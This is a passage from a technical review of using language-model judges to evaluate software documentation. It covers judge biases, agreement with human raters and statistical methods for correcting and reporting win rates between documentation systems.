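But alpha also falls when a judge uses the scale differently from people, which wouldn't matter in a pairwise comparison. For conciseness, CodeLlama 7B gave a 3 to 354 of the 594 Java summaries where the human median was 5. If it had scored every summary two points lower than people did, it would still have ranked them in the same order. CodeLlama 34B had an alpha of −0.11 for content, yet on average it scored GPT-4's summaries highest and GPT-3.5's second highest, as people did.

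These results show that small models from 2023 were poor at scoring summaries. A current small model might still be able to choose the better of two summaries, since Liusie and colleagues found that comparisons worked much better than written scores for a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Model cards and data cards

In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026) built a system that writes documentation for models (model cards) and datasets (data cards). It reads a scientific paper and the matching page on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and refines its questions to fill in each field. If a field is still empty, the system can borrow content from similar cards.

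The study compared these cards with the output of a single prompt, the output of CardGen (an older system that uses a fixed list of questions), and cards written by human annotators. The annotators could consult cards that a language model had already structured, so they didn't start from scratch.

Two inexpensive commercial models, GPT-5-nano and Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite, scored each card from 1 to 5 on five criteria. Two groups of three master's students used the same criteria to rate cards for 50 models and 50 datasets. These are the average scores for data cards:

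| Source of the data card | GPT-5-nano | Gemini-2.5 Flash-Lite | Students, group 1 | Students, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaQE-CG | 4.47 | 4.48 | 3.34 | 2.74 |
| Human annotators | 4.31 | 4.31 | 3.59 | 3.70 |
| Single prompt | 4.30 | 4.37 | 2.97 | 2.35 |
| CardGen | 4.23 | 4.18 | 3.10 | 2.52 |

Both judges ranked the new system's cards first, while both groups of students preferred the annotators' cards. Gemini ranked the single prompt's cards second, although both groups ranked them last. Gemini and the students also disagreed on model cards, where Gemini ranked the annotators' cards last and both groups ranked them first.

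The students rated only a sample of the benchmark, which may explain part of the difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people care more about depth of explanation and suitability for the audience, but they didn't test this.

The next table shows the rank correlation between the two judges and between the two groups of students.

| Criterion | Question | Two judges | Two groups of students |
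|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Does the card reflect its sources? | 0.215 | 0.509 |
| Relevance | Does it stay on topic? | 0.228 | 0.204 |
| Accuracy | Are its statements correct? | 0.204 | 0.358 |
| Consistency | Is it free of contradictions? | 0.118 | 0.310 |
| Usefulness | Does it help someone use the model or dataset? | 0.331 | 0.446 |

The students agreed more than the judges did on every criterion except relevance. Consistency is the only criterion a judge can fully check without sources, yet the judges agreed least on it. One likely reason is that they scored nearly everything high, with averages between 4.47 and 4.81 for every source of cards, so there was little variation to agree on.

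The students' ratings correlated only moderately, but both groups ranked the four sources in the same order for both types of card. Averages over many cards can therefore be stable even when ratings of single cards are noisy. The same is true of the judges. They agreed on first place for data cards but disagreed with both groups of students, so adding a second judge model would not have revealed the disagreement with the students.

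### Guides to whole repositories

Researchers often have judges check long documentation against a list. In *RepoSummary*, a program took each feature from the human-written documentation and found the five most similar generated features. GPT-5 and Claude 4 then identified the things and actions that each description mentioned. A generated feature was relevant if it shared at least one thing and one action with the human-written feature, and coverage was complete if the relevant features together included all the things and actions in the human-written one. DeepSeek V3.1 decided when the two judges disagreed.

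The judges' scores correlated strongly with human scores, with rank correlations of 0.590 to 0.839, but the judges were large models that had a reference to compare against. The human scores came from two of the study's authors and covered only two Java projects.

The correlations also hide a reversal between two systems. One measure was the share of generated features that matched something in the human documentation:

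| System and the model it ran on | Human score | Judges' score |
|---|---|---|
| RepoSummary, GPT-4o mini | 55.3% | 68.0% |
| HGEN, GPT-4o mini | 49.5% | 69.7% |
| RepoSummary, Claude 3 | 57.6% | 69.3% |
| HGEN, Claude 3 | 42.5% | 70.0% |

People scored RepoSummary higher than HGEN, an older system, with both models, while the judges scored HGEN slightly higher. The judges scored both systems too high, especially HGEN. On complete coverage, both people and the judges scored RepoSummary higher.

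GPT-5 and Claude 4 also disagreed with each other about what counts as covering a feature. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was about 0.32 for RepoSummary, 0.28 for HGEN and 0.07 for a third system, HMCS. In one example, a generated feature included everything in the human one, but Claude 4 rejected it because it also included much more. The same question arises when a small judge compares a README that gives a broad overview with one that describes each feature separately, and the judge's prompt contains no rule for answering it.

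Hoang, Le-Anh and colleagues (2025), in *CodeWiki*, also used a list of requirements, which language models derived from each project's official documentation. Three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT OSS 120B and Kimi K2, decided whether the generated documentation met each one. On average, documentation from their own system, CodeWiki, scored 68.8%, and documentation from DeepWiki, a commercial system, scored 64.1%.

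In a small pilot study, a business analyst, an AI researcher and a software engineer compared the two systems' documentation for three projects without knowing which system had written which. They preferred CodeWiki in seven of nine comparisons. If they had chosen by coin toss, CodeWiki would have had a 9% chance of winning at least seven.

| Project | CodeWiki's lead according to the judges | People who preferred CodeWiki |
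|---|---|---|
| svelte | 3.5 points | 2 of 3 |
| OpenHands | 9.4 points | 3 of 3 |
| puppeteer | 18.5 points | 2 of 3 |

Hoang and colleagues see a correlation between the size of the lead and people's preferences, but the project with the largest lead received no more votes than the one with the smallest. The pilot also left out the two projects where the judges scored DeepWiki higher, so it can't show whether people would prefer DeepWiki there too.

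The judges in all these studies assessed one text at a time. No published study seems to have compared a small two-logit judge's choices between pieces of documentation with those of human readers. The closest results for a two-logit judge are Qwen2.5-7B's on chat answers. The studies of cards and repositories give reason to expect lower agreement on documentation than on chat answers, but they don't show how much lower.

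### Length and style

Model judges may reward different qualities than the people they are meant to represent do. Mittal and colleagues looked for such differences in their data on developers' choices. A language model and human annotators listed how the paired texts differed, such as in clarity or error handling. A language model then marked which text in each pair did better on each criterion.

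The researchers fitted one logistic regression to the developers' choices and a separate one to each judge's choices. A criterion's weight in a regression shows how strongly the criterion predicts which text wins when the other criteria stay the same. If a criterion has a larger weight for the judges than for the developers, the judges reward it more.

Judges and developers gave significantly different weights to eight criteria. In chats about programming, judges preferred longer explanations of the code and developers preferred shorter ones. In code completion, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code fitted its purpose, and less to whether it was explicit and clear. These weights depend on how well a language model marked the criteria, but they are more informative than a single agreement score.

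The result on explanations may not apply to READMEs. A developer in the middle of a task may want a short answer, while someone new to a project may want every installation step. Norman and colleagues found that judges don't all favour length either.

A team can measure length bias on its own pairs by comparing the judge's choices with those of human readers. If the judge picks the longer README in 70% of pairs and readers do so in 55%, the judge picks it 15 percentage points too often. The 70% alone does not prove a bias, because the longer README may often be better.

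Changes in form can also affect a judge of code. Crupi and colleagues rewrote functions that GPT-4-turbo had correctly accepted, without changing what they do, for example by renaming a variable or replacing one type of loop with another. GPT-4-turbo then rejected 21% of the Java functions and 36% of the Python ones. Some of these reversals may be chance, because the researchers did not report judging the original functions twice. A similar test for documentation would reword a README without changing its facts and measure how far the judge's preference moves.

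### Notes that praise one text

*Bias in the Loop* (Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) tested whether unsupported claims about the texts sway judges. Its open-weight judges were two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. In three tasks (writing code, repairing it, and writing tests), the judges compared two pieces of code and wrote an explanation before giving a verdict.

The researchers left the code unchanged and added one of several notes to the prompt. In one note, they wrote that 90% of developers in an earlier trial had preferred the style of answer A. In others, they described A as a refined revision or as consistent with an expert handbook. Each pair appeared in both orders, so the note sometimes favoured the better code and sometimes the worse.

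Notes about authority, refinement, tone, length and step-by-step reasoning caused large shifts in both Qwen judges across all three tasks. Accuracy often rose when the note favoured the right answer and fell sharply when it favoured the wrong one. Notes also affected a commercial GPT judge, whose accuracy at choosing between tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5% when a note credited one answer with "rich formatting and engaging trivia".

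It is somewhat reasonable for a judge to rely on the instructions in its prompt, because a refined revision is usually better than a first draft. But the experiment shows why the prompt should not say which system wrote each README or whether a reviewer has checked it. In the README study by Saleh and colleagues, for example, a label such as "reviewed version" would have given the team of agents an advantage.

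READMEs also contain self-praise, such as "production-ready" or "follows official best practices". Removing it would change the document the judge is supposed to assess. A team can instead measure its effect by adding such a sentence to one README in each of a few dozen pairs and judging each pair again in both orders. If the average preference q for the edited READMEs rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the sentence adds 0.6 on the logit scale, which would be enough to reverse many close verdicts.

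### Familiar wording

Judges might favour text that resembles their own writing. Crupi and colleagues found that all eight judges they tested underrated human-written code and overrated generated code. Their suggested explanation is that human code looks less natural to a language model.

The experiment can't establish this, however. The researchers kept only human-written functions that passed their tests, so the only mistake a judge could make about them was to call them wrong. Many of the generated functions failed their tests, so judges had many chances to call incorrect code correct. A judge unaffected by who wrote the code would show the same pattern if it made both kinds of mistake.

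The code summaries are better evidence because people rated summaries from every source. For the content of Java summaries, people gave the original developers an average of 2.97 and CodeLlama 7B 2.88. GPT-3.5-turbo gave them 3.75 and 4.46, and GPT-4-turbo gave them 3.26 and 3.51. Both judges thus preferred the generated summaries, while people saw hardly any difference. But GPT-4-turbo was more generous to the developers than to any model when it rated fluency, so it had no general bias against human writing.

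A judge may also favour its own output. GPT-4-turbo showed no such preference among the summaries and only a negligible one among the programs. The CodeLlama results are weak evidence either way because those models gave nearly constant scores. When two systems use different language models to write READMEs, choosing a judge from a third model family still seems sensible.

### Training a small judge

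Training a small model specifically to judge might make up for its size. Mittal and colleagues tested two such models, Atla Selene Mini and Prometheus 2, alongside much larger general models. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the developer on pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders. The share of such pairs, calculated from the study's accuracy figures, is in brackets.

| Judge | Code completion | Code edits | Chat |
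|---|---|---|---|
| Atla Selene Mini (8B) | 59.0% (64%) | 51.8% (61%) | 63.8% (30%) |
| Prometheus 2 (7B) | 53.6% (55%) | 52.2% (50%) | 58.8% (43%) |
| GPT-4o | 53.8% (72%) | 54.1% (64%) | 63.6% (77%) |
| GPT-5 | 62.7% (86%) | 53.4% (76%) | 62.3% (83%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% (82%) | 54.0% (72%) | 64.5% (81%) |

The trained 8-billion-parameter judge was about as accurate as GPT-5 on chats where its verdict was stable. But its verdict was stable on only 30% of chats, and those may have been the easiest. Its low token limit probably contributed, since it was less accurate on prompts that the program had to cut. Averaging two-logit scores over both orders would produce a winner for the remaining pairs, but the study doesn't show how often that winner would be right.

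GRM-Gemma, a 2-billion-parameter reward model, scores each text separately, so the order of the texts can't affect its verdict. It had the highest overall accuracy of the 13 judges on code completion, at 60.8%, but only because of its suspicious result on cut prompts.

Even a perfect judge could not have matched every choice. On 30 examples from each task, a majority of human annotators agreed with the original developer on 83% of completions, 67% of edits and 70% of chats. The judges' results on edits look less poor beside that 67%, but they are still close to guessing.

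Training on code can help a small judge follow an output format. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave a verdict in the required format about 99% of the time, while a general Qwen judge did so for only about 44% of inputs and often kept writing until it ran out of space. A two-logit judge would gain little from this because it doesn't need to follow a format. The training on code also did not protect the judge from the misleading notes.

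The evidence that training helps is therefore mixed. Subramanian likewise found that Kev-4B, after special training, was about as accurate as an ordinary model of the same size that answered without reasoning. Training on pairs of READMEs might help more than training on chat or code, but the judge could also learn its labellers' preferences for length or formatting. Testing the judge would require separate labels from repositories not used in its training.

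### Testing documentation by using it

Another way to evaluate documentation is to test what a reader can do with it. *Evaluating Repository-level Software Documentation via Question Answering and Feature-Driven Development* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the readers. Their benchmark, SWD-Bench, contains 4,170 entries from 12 well-known Python projects. Each entry starts from a pull request, a set of changes that a developer proposed and the project accepted.

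Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a description of what each change added, using the code, the discussion around it and related problem reports. Each description then led to three tasks:

- Detection: is this feature present in the current version of the project?
- Localisation: which files implement it?
- Completion: what are the missing details, such as a parameter or function name, in a version of the description with gaps?

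The answers come from the project's history, so scoring doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. Two experts checked 100 of the entries and agreed almost perfectly with each other.

For each question, a program retrieved the most relevant passages of the documentation, up to a limit of 1,024, 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered from those passages. The researchers used 480 entries and repeated every run three times. The table shows the results for Gemini with up to 4,096 tokens. Detection is scored by balanced accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The localisation score (F1) is high only if the model names most of the right files and few wrong ones. The completion score is the share of details the model got exactly right.

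| Documentation | Detection | Localisation | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.6% | 31.6% | 19.7% |
| DeepWiki | 56.1% | 57.3% | 26.4% |
| AutoDoc | 60.8% | 64.7% | 27.1% |
| Chat (one function or class at a time) | 60.9% | 63.2% | 27.9% |
| Human-written | 63.0% | 68.2% | 28.1% |
| DocAgent | 63.1% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| RepoAgent | 69.5% | 71.1% | 30.1% |
| RepoAgent with source code | 76.3% | 80.4% | 31.3% |

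All the documentation helped, and RepoAgent's helped most with both models. RepoAgent describes each function and class using information about how the whole repository fits together. Replacing half of its documentation with source code improved the answers further. But even the best documentation supplied less than a third of the missing details.

A judge can miss such differences. In one example, the question concerned a feature of pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The model could fill in all four missing details from RepoAgent's documentation but none from the Chat documentation. A language-model judge that scored the two documents separately gave both 5 out of 5. Wang and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their argument, so it doesn't show how often judges miss such differences. A pairwise judge would have had to choose one document, but without the source code it might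 have chosen either.

In the main benchmark, the models only answer questions and don't build any features. In a separate test, the coding agent SWE-Agent tried to fix 57 real software problems with and without generated documentation. It fixed 25 without documentation, 27 with DeepWiki, 28 with either AutoDoc or DocAgent, and 30 with RepoAgent. This order is consistent with the question results, but the best and worst documentation differ by only three problems, which could easily be chance.

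SWD-Bench also favours some kinds of documentation over others. Its questions are about files and parameters, which favours detailed descriptions of functions over a readable overview. The retrieval program finds the relevant passages, so poor organisation barely lowers a document's score. The program also labels each passage with the path of its documentation file, which could help systems whose files mirror the structure of the code. A language model can also use dense technical text that would discourage a human newcomer.

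A README would need different tasks. A program could follow each README's installation instructions on a clean computer, run the first example and record whether it works. A model or a person could then answer questions that new users often ask, using only the README.

The results could also serve as labels for testing the pairwise judge. Suppose that in 40 of the 180 repositories, one README leads to a working installation and the other doesn't. If the judge prefers the working one in 24 of the 40, it is right 60% of the time, with a standard error of about eight percentage points. That would be too little evidence to say that it recognises working instructions better than chance.

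## From single judgments to a claim about two systems

To claim that system X documents software better than system Y, a team has to combine many preference probabilities into one number, usually a win rate.

### Counting verdicts or averaging probabilities

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes three ways to do this. A program can count every probability above 0.5 as a win for X. It can count in the same way but treat anything from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie, worth half a win. Or it can use the probabilities themselves, which amounts to averaging them. Three pairs are enough to make these methods disagree:

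| Probabilities for X | Count | Count with ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.60, 0.10 | 67% | 67% | 43% |
| 0.52, 0.51, 0.40 | 67% | 33% | 48% |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.90 | 33% | 33% | 60% |

In the top row, X wins by counting and loses by averaging, because one lopsided pair outweighs two narrow wins.

The two numbers also measure different things. Suppose a well-calibrated judge returns 0.6 for X in every repository. X then wins 100% of the pairs by count, although readers would prefer Y's documentation 40% of the time. The average probability is 60%, which matches the rate at which readers would prefer X. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) proves the general result that if the probabilities are calibrated, their average estimates the human win rate.

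An uncalibrated judge gives no such assurance. *Who can we trust?* explains that counting wins can work better when a judge's probabilities contradict each other, because it keeps only the direction of each comparison. But *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* got more accurate rankings from the probabilities. It seems sensible to choose one method before seeing any results and to report both. If the two methods produce different winners, the cause is probably a few lopsided pairs, which are worth reading.

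### How certain a win rate is

For a win rate w from n independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}$$

If the judge prefers X in 58% of 200 pairs, each from a different repository, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is 51% to 65%, so X seems to be ahead. For an average of the judge's probabilities, the standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs. This standard error is usually smaller, but the average also tends to be closer to 50%.

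Now suppose the 200 pairs are docstrings, 20 from each of ten repositories. Functions in one repository share a subject, naming habits and existing comments, so a system that documents one of them well will probably do well on the others. The pairs are therefore not independent. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which a program can calculate from X's total in each repository:

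$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c (k_c - m_c w)^2}$$

Here X wins k_c of the m_c pairs from repository c, and w is the overall win rate. Each bracket is the gap between X's wins in a repository and the number that the overall win rate would predict. If X does unusually well in some repositories and unusually badly in others, these gaps are large and the standard error grows. With m pairs per repository and a correlation of ρ between them, the correction multiplies the standard error by about

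$$\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

A correlation of only 0.1 raises the standard error from 3.5 to 5.9 points, so the interval runs from 46% to 70%. If all 20 pairs in a repository always had the same winner, the study would have ten independent results and a standard error of 15.6 points.

Ten repositories are also too few to trust this formula, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which describes averages of many independent values. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tested such intervals on simulated clusters of questions, and they failed. A Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate did better.

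### One result per repository

A simpler approach is to reduce each repository to a single result. *Standards-Guided and Dependency-Aware Code-Level Documentation Generation* did this for ten Python repositories, comparing GPT-5-mini's average score for CodeDoc, the study's own system, with the scores for other systems. It then applied the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences by size and checks whether those favouring one system outweigh the rest. CodeDoc led RepoAgent by 0.39 to 0.55 points on a five-point scale, depending on the criteria and the scoring procedure, and all these differences were statistically significant.

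With ten repositories, a result has to be nearly unanimous to count as evidence. If two systems were equally good, one or the other would still win at least nine repositories in 2% of cases and at least eight in 11% of cases.

This test accounts for variation between repositories, but not for an error that the judge repeats in all of them. GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the documentation, and CodeDoc's prompts contained the judge's scoring criteria. CodeDoc could therefore gain points in every repository just for following those criteria. As a check, three graduate students rated 45 pairs without knowing which system wrote which text. They put CodeDoc 0.52 points ahead of RepoAgent, compared with 0.55 for the judge. This agreement is encouraging, but the pairs came from only three repositories, and the students used the same criteria.

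### When the judge's errors favour one system

Return to the 58% win rate from 200 separate repositories. Suppose the judge sides with people in 80% of the pairs where they prefer X, but in only 60% of those where they prefer Y. It then wrongly picks X in 40% of the pairs where people prefer Y. If θ is the share of pairs in which people prefer X, the judge's win rate should be

$$0.58 = 0.80\,\theta + 0.40\,(1-\theta)$$

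Solving for θ gives the corrected win rate:

$$\theta = \frac{0.58-0.40}{0.80-0.40} = 0.45$$

If people prefer X in 90 of 200 pairs and Y in the other 110, the judge picks X in 72 of the 90 and 44 of the 110, which is 116 pairs in total, or 58%. The judge therefore puts X ahead, although people prefer Y more often.

Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges. The denominator, 0.40, is the sum of the two agreement rates minus one, called Youden's J. A judge that guesses has a J of 0, so no correction can recover the human preference from its verdicts.

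Dividing by 0.40 also increases the standard error from 3.5 to 8.7 points. The 95% interval is now 28% to 62%, so the correction removes the evidence for X without establishing that Y is better.

Even 8.7 points is too low, because it treats the two agreement rates as known exactly. Write q_X and q_Y for the two rates, and m_X and m_Y for the numbers of human-labelled pairs behind them. Lee and colleagues give the full formula:

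$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{w(1-w)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\frac{q_Y(1-q_Y)}{m_Y} + \theta^2\frac{q_X(1-q_X)}{m_X}\right]$$

If the rates come from 100 other pairs, and people prefer X in 45 of them and Y in 55, the standard error rises to about 14 points.

### Whether the judge adds anything to the human labels

Those 100 labels alone give a win rate of 45%, with a standard error of only 5 points. In this example, the team would do better to ignore the judge and count the labels.

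Lee and colleagues work out when the correction is worth making. By their formula, the judge must agree with people at least 85% of the time, even with unlimited judged pairs, if the systems are evenly matched and it recognises wins for either equally well. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, so whether the correction is worth making depends on the task. Qwen2.5-7B agreed with people on roughly three quarters of the chat pairs described earlier, well short of 85%.

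The correction did work as intended on Chatbot Arena. With a tenth of the pairs labelled and GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, it reduced the bias in the win rates of all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide.

A method called PPI++ (prediction-powered inference) makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human win rate on the labelled pairs and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's win rates on the unlabelled and labelled pairs:

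$$\hat\theta = \text{human}_{\text{labelled}} + \lambda\,(\text{judge}_{\text{unlabelled}} - \text{judge}_{\text{labelled}})$$

When the judge is poor, the weight λ is small and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the example, λ would be about 0.4 with many unlabelled pairs. If the judge preferred X in 60% of the labelled pairs and 58% of the unlabelled ones, the estimate would move from 45% to 44.2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that, for judges that give two-way verdicts, this method is more precise than the older correction.

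The gain is still small with a weak judge. An unlimited number of its judgments would lower the standard error from 5.0 to 4.6 points. A judge that agreed with people 90% of the time on both kinds of pair would lower it to 3.0 points for evenly matched systems, the same reduction that 2.8 times as many labels would give.

### Calibrated win rates

These corrections use only the judge's verdicts, while Sood's method also uses the strength of each preference. It estimates from labelled pairs how often people prefer X at each judge score, then applies that relationship to the unlabelled pairs and averages the results. For a two-logit judge, the score could be the order-averaged logit difference q.

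One version uses a symmetric curve that always gives 0.5 when the score is zero. This is equivalent to temperature scaling, and it cannot correct a judge that favours one system. In the example above, the judge agrees with people in 69% of all pairs. Applying this rate equally to verdicts for X and for Y gives an estimated win rate of 53% for X. Estimating the rates separately shows that people prefer X in 62% of the pairs that the judge gives to X and in 21% of those it gives to Y, which leads to the correct estimate of 45%.

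Sood reanalysed a public sample of chat answers, with GPT-4.1-nano as the judge and GPT-5, instead of people, supplying the trusted labels. In 49 comparisons on the same prompts, the judge scored both answers equally 23 times and was right in 22 of the other 26. But 18 of those 22 correct judgments involved a system labelled "unhelpful". Between the other two systems, the judge was right in four of eight, so easy comparisons can make a judge look accurate.

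Cai and colleagues designed DIAL for larger sets of systems. It removes each judge's order effect, finds the pattern of preferences that the judges share, and uses human comparisons to set how closely it follows that pattern. Comparing 20 chat models with human data alone requires estimating 19 differences in strength. If people share the judges' pattern, the human data is needed to estimate only one number, which is how strongly they share it. When the pattern predicts human choices badly, DIAL gives more weight to the human data.

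On Chatbot Arena, DIAL ranked the models well from few human comparisons, while a ranking from human data alone needed 800 to give usable estimates in every test. But with only two systems, both methods have just one difference to estimate, so DIAL saves no labels.

### When the correction fails

The same 58% can mean something very different if the judge's errors change. Suppose the team measured its agreement rates of 80% and 60% on small libraries, but on large applications the judge agrees with people in 60% of the pairs where they prefer X and 80% of those where they prefer Y. A judge's win rate of 58% on applications would then correspond to a human win rate of 95%:

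$$\frac{0.58-0.20}{0.60-0.20} = 0.95$$

Applying the rates from the libraries would give 45%. Lee and colleagues' correction still works when people prefer X more or less often, provided the judge's two agreement rates stay the same.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows what happens when a judge's error rates differ between systems. Two large judges marked answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as right or wrong, without comparing the two models' answers directly. On biology questions, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

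| Method | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 31B | Mathematics, Mistral Large | Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 | −4.6 | −3.8 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 | −8.9 | −5.7 |
| PPI++ with labels for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 | −0.9 | −0.8 |

On biology, correcting both models with the same error rates made an already wrong result worse, and the true value lay well outside the confidence intervals. PPI++ identified the better model but overestimated its lead. On mathematics, the judge's error rates for the two models did not differ significantly, yet the shared correction still showed a clear winner when the models were almost equal. Finding no significant difference in error rates is therefore not enough to justify using the same rates for both models.

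In a pairwise comparison of X and Y, the labels are specific to that pair of systems, so the danger is in reusing them for other systems or repositories. Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval for each system, and weakening the claim when J is low or differs between systems.

### Ranking more than two systems

When several systems are compared, a system's win rate depends on its opponents, so one that has faced only weak opponents looks better than it is. The Bradley–Terry strengths described earlier account for this. If X, Y and Z have strengths of 1.0, 0.4 and 0, X should beat Y in 65% of pairs, Y should beat Z in 60% and X should beat Z in 73%.

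A program chooses the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. *Efficient LLM Comparative Assessment* (2024) introduced a "soft" version for language-model judges, which uses preference probabilities instead. It maximises

$$\sum_{i,j}\left[p_{ij}\ln\sigma(s_i-s_j) + (1-p_{ij})\ln\big(1-\sigma(s_i-s_j)\big)\right]$$

where p is the preference probability, s is a system's strength and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). With two systems, the solution simply reproduces the average preference probability, so the model adds nothing to a win rate.

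The model can greatly reduce the number of judgments needed when there are more texts to rank. In *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, Fathullah and Gales (2025) ranked 16 summaries of each news article in SummEval, for which a full set has 240 comparisons. They repeatedly compared the two summaries whose order in the current ranking was most likely to be wrong. With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge and both orders averaged, this method needed 16 to 24 comparisons to reach 90% of the full set's rank correlation with human ratings on three of the four qualities, while an earlier selection rule needed 36 to 63.

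Making fewer comparisons doesn't make the judge any better. Even with all the comparisons, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.47 for the 7-billion one and 0.52 for the 14-billion one.

*Who can we trust?* also estimates how much weight each of several judges deserves, without human labels. Judges whose preferences fit a single ranking get more weight than judges whose preferences are often circular. This weighting improved rankings on the paper's benchmarks, but a judge that always picks the longer README also has preferences that fit a single ranking.

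### Pairwise rankings against accuracy

When questions have known answers, researchers can check whether pairwise judgments rank systems correctly. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) does this on five benchmarks, with 10 to 27 language models on each. A judge saw two answers, but not the solution, and chose the one it judged more likely to be correct. The paper fits Bradley–Terry strengths to these choices and compares the resulting ranking with the models' ranking by actual accuracy. For comparison, the judge also marked each answer separately. The table gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

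| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b, pairwise | Phi-4, pairwise | Phi-4, separate marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.44 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 0.82 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 0.56 | 0.16 | −0.48 |

A tau of 0.88 on MMLU-Pro means only 4 of the 66 pairs of models were in the wrong order. Phi-4, the only judge in the study with fewer than 15 billion parameters, ranked models far better by comparing answers than by grading them. But its ranking on SimpleQA was nearly useless. Phi-4 itself answers only 4.5% of those questions correctly, and a judge that has to check a README's facts without the source code may also lack the knowledge it needs.

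The judges sometimes ranked models correctly for reasons other than recognising correct answers. In about 58% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, yet gpt-oss-20b reached an average tau of 0.68 using only these pairs. One reason was that weaker models often repeated themselves after finishing an answer. When the researchers added such repetition to one of two equally correct or incorrect answers, OpenAI's o3 became much less likely to choose it. The repetition made no clear difference when only one answer was right.

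Polished formatting can help a judge rank documentation systems only while it correlates with accuracy. If a weak system learned to imitate the formatting of better ones, it would mislead the judge.

The models also differed greatly in ability, from Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters to Claude Opus 4, and the researchers removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's. Restoring those models on GSM8K lowered tau only from 0.85 to 0.82. Still, a high correlation across a dozen or more models is weak evidence that any one close pair is ranked correctly, and two documentation systems that run on the same language model may be very close.
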